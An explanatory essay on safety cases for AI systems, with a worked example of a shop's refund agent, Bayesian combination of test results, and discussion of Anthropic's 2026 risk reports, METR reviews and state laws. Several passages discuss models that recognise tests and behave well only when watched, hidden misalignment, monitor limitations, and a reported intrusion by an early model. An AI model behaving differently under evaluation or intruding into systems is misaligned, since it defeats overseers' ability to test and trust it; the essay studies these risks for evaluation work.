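The variety of situations a model faces therefore matters more than how long it is observed. We can learn more from a month in which a model has real chances to cheat unnoticed than from another year of routine work. But giving an untrusted model such chances is dangerous, and it may recognise simulated ones as tests.

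Developers already rely on a record of past use as evidence of safety. According to the news site SOFX, much of Anthropic's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 came from its continuity with earlier models, which many people had used without signs of intentional misalignment. Yet an early version of Opus 4.6 was responsible for the January intrusion that Anthropic did not notice until August.

That incident does not refute the argument. The model had tried eight times to give up the task, and Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. But Anthropic's records had contained evidence of an intrusion for seven months while the company believed there had been none. A long record with no known incidents is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that someone has searched it with a method known to detect such incidents.

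## How should a safety case combine these kinds of evidence?

A clean benchmark result is weak evidence about how an agent behaves after fifty messages, and a clean month of monitoring is weak evidence about next month's version. A developer who relies on both needs to explain which conclusion each one supports. A safety case organises that explanation into claims, evidence and arguments:

- A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "this agent does not refund more than a customer paid".
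- Evidence is the facts that bear on the claim, such as a test in which 500 attempts to get a larger refund all failed.
- An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here, it might be that the 500 attempts resemble those a dishonest customer would make.

Without an argument linking the evidence to the claim, a reader can't tell whether the test was relevant. Feakins and colleagues criticise a framework for AI that supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with evidence but no such argument. A full case has several layers because its writers divide the main claim into smaller ones until they can find evidence for each.

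### From nuclear power to AI

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Regulators who use them set a goal and ask each operator to show how it will meet that goal, instead of giving everyone the same detailed rules. That flexibility suits AI, where detailed rules could be out of date within months.

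In 2024, Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. proposed safety cases for frontier AI, partly because other industries already used them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to this work in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute has built templates for particular arguments.

Developers had mostly relied on the simpler argument that a model was safe because it could not do anything very dangerous. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR explained that more capable models would force developers to argue instead that "the AI cannot do dangerous things given we're looking at it super hard". The evidence then has to cover the safeguards as well as the model.

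*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have already saturated. The tests can no longer show that a model is unable to automate research, though a model that passes them may still be unable to do so.

### A case for a shop's agent

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to answer customers' questions, look up their orders and issue refunds of up to $100. The shop's main claim is that version 3 of the agent, with its classifier on, is safe enough to do this for adults who write in English. The shop lists the harms it is worried about and divides the main claim into five smaller ones:

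| Claim | Evidence | What it rules out | What it leaves open | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent very rarely helps with fraud | Clean 520-prompt benchmark and two clean red-team campaigns | A high failure rate on attacks like those tested | New attacks, or a model that recognises tests | The model or classifier changes |
| It stays within its authority | Simulated tasks, and a separate program that blocks larger refunds | Single refunds above $100 | Many small wrongful refunds | The agent gets a new tool or a higher limit |
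| It stays safe throughout a conversation | Survival curve over 40 messages | Common failures within 40 messages | Longer conversations | The shop allows more than 40 messages |
| It suits the shop's customers | Tests with profiles of different adults, and an over-refusal rate on real questions | Common failures for the adults profiled | Children, and other languages | A new group of users arrives |
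| The shop will notice harm and stop it | Staged release, and a monitor tested with planted cases | Frequent harm of the kinds planted | Slow harms, and kinds nobody planted | Incidents exceed a set limit, or the monitor stops running |

The main claim also depends on the shop's list of harms being complete. If nobody thought of the agent revealing a customer's address to a violent former partner, all five claims could be true and the agent could still be dangerous.

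The refund claim is the strongest of the five because it depends least on the model's behaviour. An agent completely fooled by an attacker still can't issue a $5,000 refund if the separate program works. The shop can test that program much more thoroughly than it can test a language model.

### What makes a claim expire

An expired claim may still be true, but the old evidence no longer supports it well enough. If the shop starts serving customers in Portuguese, it has to test for fraud and customer suitability again, but the evidence for the refund limit still holds. If it replaces the model, it has to review nearly everything.

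Anthropic has used conditions of this kind. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) set out when the findings would also cover later models. The findings covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. In April 2026, a new model led Anthropic to publish an updated assessment, which put the risk at "very low" but higher than for earlier models.

A limit on incidents needs an exact rule, because a few incidents may be due to chance. Suppose the shop will tolerate one serious incident in 10,000 conversations. It has 20,000 conversations a month and its monitor catches half of all incidents, so an agent exactly at the limit would average one flag a month.

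| Flags in a month that void the claim | Chance if the agent is exactly at the limit | Chance if it is five times over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 63% | 99% |
| 2 or more | 26% | 96% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 73% |

Suspending the agent after one flag would often stop an agent that was within the limit, while waiting for four would miss a much worse agent in about a quarter of months. The shop could investigate every flag and suspend the agent at two. It should choose the rule before release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad month.

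### Combining the test results

We can use the likelihood ratios from earlier to show how much the tests add to the shop's fraud claim. All the numbers are illustrative. As before, an unsafe agent helps with one fraudulent request in 1,000, and an acceptable one with one in 2,000. A red-team campaign has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe agent and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one.

Suppose the shop starts with even odds that the agent is unsafe. The clean benchmark has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, and each clean campaign has a ratio of 0.11. If the results are independent for each type of agent, the shop can multiply them:

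*Odds that the agent is unsafe = 1 × 0.77 × 0.11 × 0.11 ≈ 0.0095*

(The result uses the unrounded ratios.) Odds of 0.0095 correspond to a probability of 0.9%. Most of that fall comes from the two campaigns.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that an unsafe agent recognises all the tests and behaves well in them. The chance that an unsafe agent passes everything is then:

*0.05 + 0.95 × 0.594 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.056*

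An acceptable agent passes everything with probability 0.771 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.625. The combined likelihood ratio is 0.056 ÷ 0.625, or about 0.089, and the probability that the agent is unsafe is 8%.

| Clean results so far | Chance the agent is unsafe, if results are independent | Chance if 5% of unsafe agents recognise every test |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.5% | 44.4% |
| Benchmark and one campaign | 7.9% | 13.3% |
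| Benchmark and two campaigns | 0.9% | 8.2% |
| Benchmark and three campaigns | 0.1% | 8.3% |

Passing the third campaign would be strong evidence of safety if the results were independent, but here it is useless. By then, nearly all the unsafe agents that could still be passing are ones that recognise tests, and they will pass the next one too. The probability that the agent is unsafe even rises slightly, because an agent that recognises tests always passes, while an acceptable agent sometimes fails.

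The shop would learn more from evidence without the same weakness, such as replayed customer conversations, which are hard for a model to tell from live ones. Suppose the shop replays 3,000 real requests for help with fraud and finds no harmful answers. If unsafe agents fail on these at their usual rate, the likelihood ratio is 0.22, and the probability that the agent is unsafe falls from 8% to about 2%.

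Tests can share other weaknesses. If the same judge labels the benchmark and the campaigns, both will miss any kind of fraud that the judge can't recognise. Failures can also share a cause. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four intrusions into real systems happened in tests built by one outside partner. Several test suites from that partner would have given a developer less independent evidence than their number suggested.

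### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The reports assess catastrophic risks from the company's activities as a whole, including models it uses only internally. The August 2026 edition covers Model 2, which is more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and which Anthropic had not released.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post that works through the report, considers its section on misalignment more formal than the others. That section concerns models that might misuse their access to an organisation's systems in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic divides its argument into eight claims, five of which concern faults the models might have and whether safeguards would contain them:

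| Fault | Claim about the fault | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

The remaining claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can keep hidden, that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats.

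Anthropic has the least confidence in its safeguards against pervasive misalignment, so that part of the argument depends heavily on the fault being absent. The company gives four reasons to think it is absent:

- Experience with earlier models makes it unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to cause trouble makes it somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these particular models makes it somewhat unlikely.
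- The alignment assessment, which includes the tests, makes it unlikely.

The conclusion, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four reasons would support alone. That is justified if each reason adds something new. Suppose each one cuts the odds to a third of their previous value. Four independent reasons would cut the odds to 1/81 of their original value, but only to 1/27 if one reason repeated another. The reasons probably overlap somewhat, because part of the good record of earlier models comes from the same kinds of test.

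Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risk, has questioned how much alignment assessments add to what people should already expect. Discussing the April update, it suggested that models at that level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before anyone tested them. If so, most of the confidence in the conclusion came from that earlier expectation, which a developer can't count on having for much more capable models.

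Monitoring supports the claims about safeguards. Anthropic describes how it tested its monitors and includes a list of their limitations, so a reader can ask how often a monitor would catch a real problem. The company also lists four limitations of the whole misalignment argument, each of which threatens a different part:

| Limitation | What it would weaken |
|---|---|
| Models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes | The claim that such abilities are unlikely |
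| Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow | The argument from earlier models |
| Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes | The alignment assessment |
| Some context-dependent faults may be more harmful and harder to find | The claim that their expected harm is low |

Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" in August. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to the intrusions by its models. Anthropic therefore used evidence from outside the usual tests in its safety case.

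Expiry conditions don't help when a premise was false from the start, because nothing has to change for the claim to be wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and listed classifiers among the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those classifiers did not run on some traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic later revised the February rating for the worse. A safety case should therefore include evidence that each safeguard is running everywhere the argument assumes it is.

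The choice of threats is also open to challenge. The personal blog notes that the August report has no chapter on cyber risk, even though cyber incidents drove most of the changes. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* concerns faults that spread between copies of a model during use. Redwood Research says Anthropic analysed this well in its April update but never mentioned it in the later sections on overall risk. A good analysis of one threat adds little to a safety case if the conclusion doesn't take it into account.

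### What METR's reviews found

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the February report's conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but rejected Anthropic's argument for it. Most of the company's tests in this area had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

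The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as sixteen who put it at zero. Five employees first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify. One never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but warned that such conversations could lower people's answers.

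The argument also lacked a step. Anthropic argued that the model could not fully automate research, but METR pointed out that a model could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research.

Anthropic had said that self-improving AI might become a concern once AI doubled the pace of progress. In the August report, it stated, with less confidence than before, that its models had not yet crossed this early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

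Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more information, but readers can check less of it:

| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic redacted |
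|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | The report and some private evidence | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment, August report | The company's internal version of the report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Automated research, October assessment | Extensive private data | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October assessment is probably the best informed of the three, but outsiders have to take more of it on trust. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say where redactions mattered. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert with the same data might have reached a different view.

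### False precision

The 8% in the worked example depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. It falls to 2.5% if the chance that an unsafe agent recognises every test is 1% instead of 5%, and rises to 25% if that chance is 20%. Someone who reads only "8%" in a summary could easily mistake it for a measurement.

The calculation still helps the shop decide what to do next. The shop should study test recognition before paying for a third campaign, whichever value in the range from 1% to 20% is correct. A developer should publish the range and the assumptions behind it, and avoid combining claims as different as fraud and refund limits into one percentage.

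Saying "very low" instead of giving a number still claims more than a survey can support if its lowest option is "below 50%". METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people answer with any percentage. More precise answers would have made the uncertainty easier to see.

### Lessons from other fields

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but neglect much of the method. They mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. Aircraft engineers reduce the chance of a crash through choices made throughout the design, and they don't consider an aircraft safe merely because it didn't crash in tests. A test such as firing birds at an engine is one step among many. Engineers also keep the safety case up to date until the aircraft goes out of service.

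AI researchers justify safety cases by their success in other fields. If they leave out the practices that made safety cases work there, that success is little evidence that the method will work for AI. The result may be what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

The criticism is largely right about arguments that consist only of clean tests. Anthropic's August argument does better, since two of its four reasons for ruling out pervasive misalignment concern training, and the company revises its reports regularly. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers can often calculate how a part will fail from the physics of its materials, while AI developers can't yet calculate a model's behaviour from its training. AI developers therefore have to rely more on tests, though they can still make safer design choices,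 such as filtering dangerous biology out of the training data or limiting the refunds an agent can issue.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires gathering evidence about risks throughout development. Greenblatt's worry is still reasonable, because a team that has to argue its product is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence.

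One possible remedy is to have someone argue the other side. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers also consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues responded that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. An independent review can serve much of the same purpose, as METR's did when it found the missing step in Anthropic's February argument.

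### Can developers judge their own products?

A developer that writes its own safety case chooses the threats, the tests and often the reviewers, and it profits if the conclusion is favourable. Companies in other industries also write their own cases, since they know their systems best, but a regulator can reject a weak case.

Developers sometimes publish evidence against themselves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming facts it could have kept private, and finds the August report moderately reassuring. That judgement assumes the company hasn't left out the worst facts, which readers of the published version can't check.

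Outside testing helps only if companies act on the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, and classed 179 of the findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company, such as a new safeguard.

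That figure probably overstates how often companies do nothing. The researchers counted a response only if the company publicly linked it to the finding, and a developer may fix a fault without announcing it. But an unannounced fix can't support a public safety case, because nobody outside the company can test whether it worked. A developer could list outside findings in its safety case, with its response to each and the result of a repeat test.

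### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within an AI company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that embedded evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access.

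Such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and question the people who make them. This lets them check premises that an outsider has to accept, such as the claim that a classifier runs on all the traffic it should. But access doesn't guarantee that they will find a problem. Anthropic's own staff had full access and missed the classifier gap for eleven months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

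Evaluators also need to be free to publish criticism. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the METR team's conclusions but can require some redactions. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Until these are settled, a safety case that cites an embedded evaluator should state who paid the evaluator, what the evaluator could see and what the company removed.

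### What state laws require

Much of this outside scrutiny is voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains rules for selecting outside reviewers and giving them access, but the company can rewrite the policy. Three American states have passed laws that make some related duties compulsory for large frontier AI developers.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the California law requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

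Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

None of the three laws requires a full safety case, but each can supply part of one. A published framework gives outsiders a standard to hold the developer to, incident reports can trigger an expiry condition, and an auditor can check whether the company did what it promised. The reporting deadlines help only after somebody has noticed an incident, and Anthropic took seven months to find the January 2026 intrusion.

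Legal compliance and a safety case can also cover different risks. Anthropic says that its risk reports may meet some regulatory requirements but aren't intended to meet them all, and that it uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense that may differ from the definition in California's law. A buyer or regulator should therefore read the claim in a published framework, risk report or completed audit before treating it as evidence that a particular product is safe.
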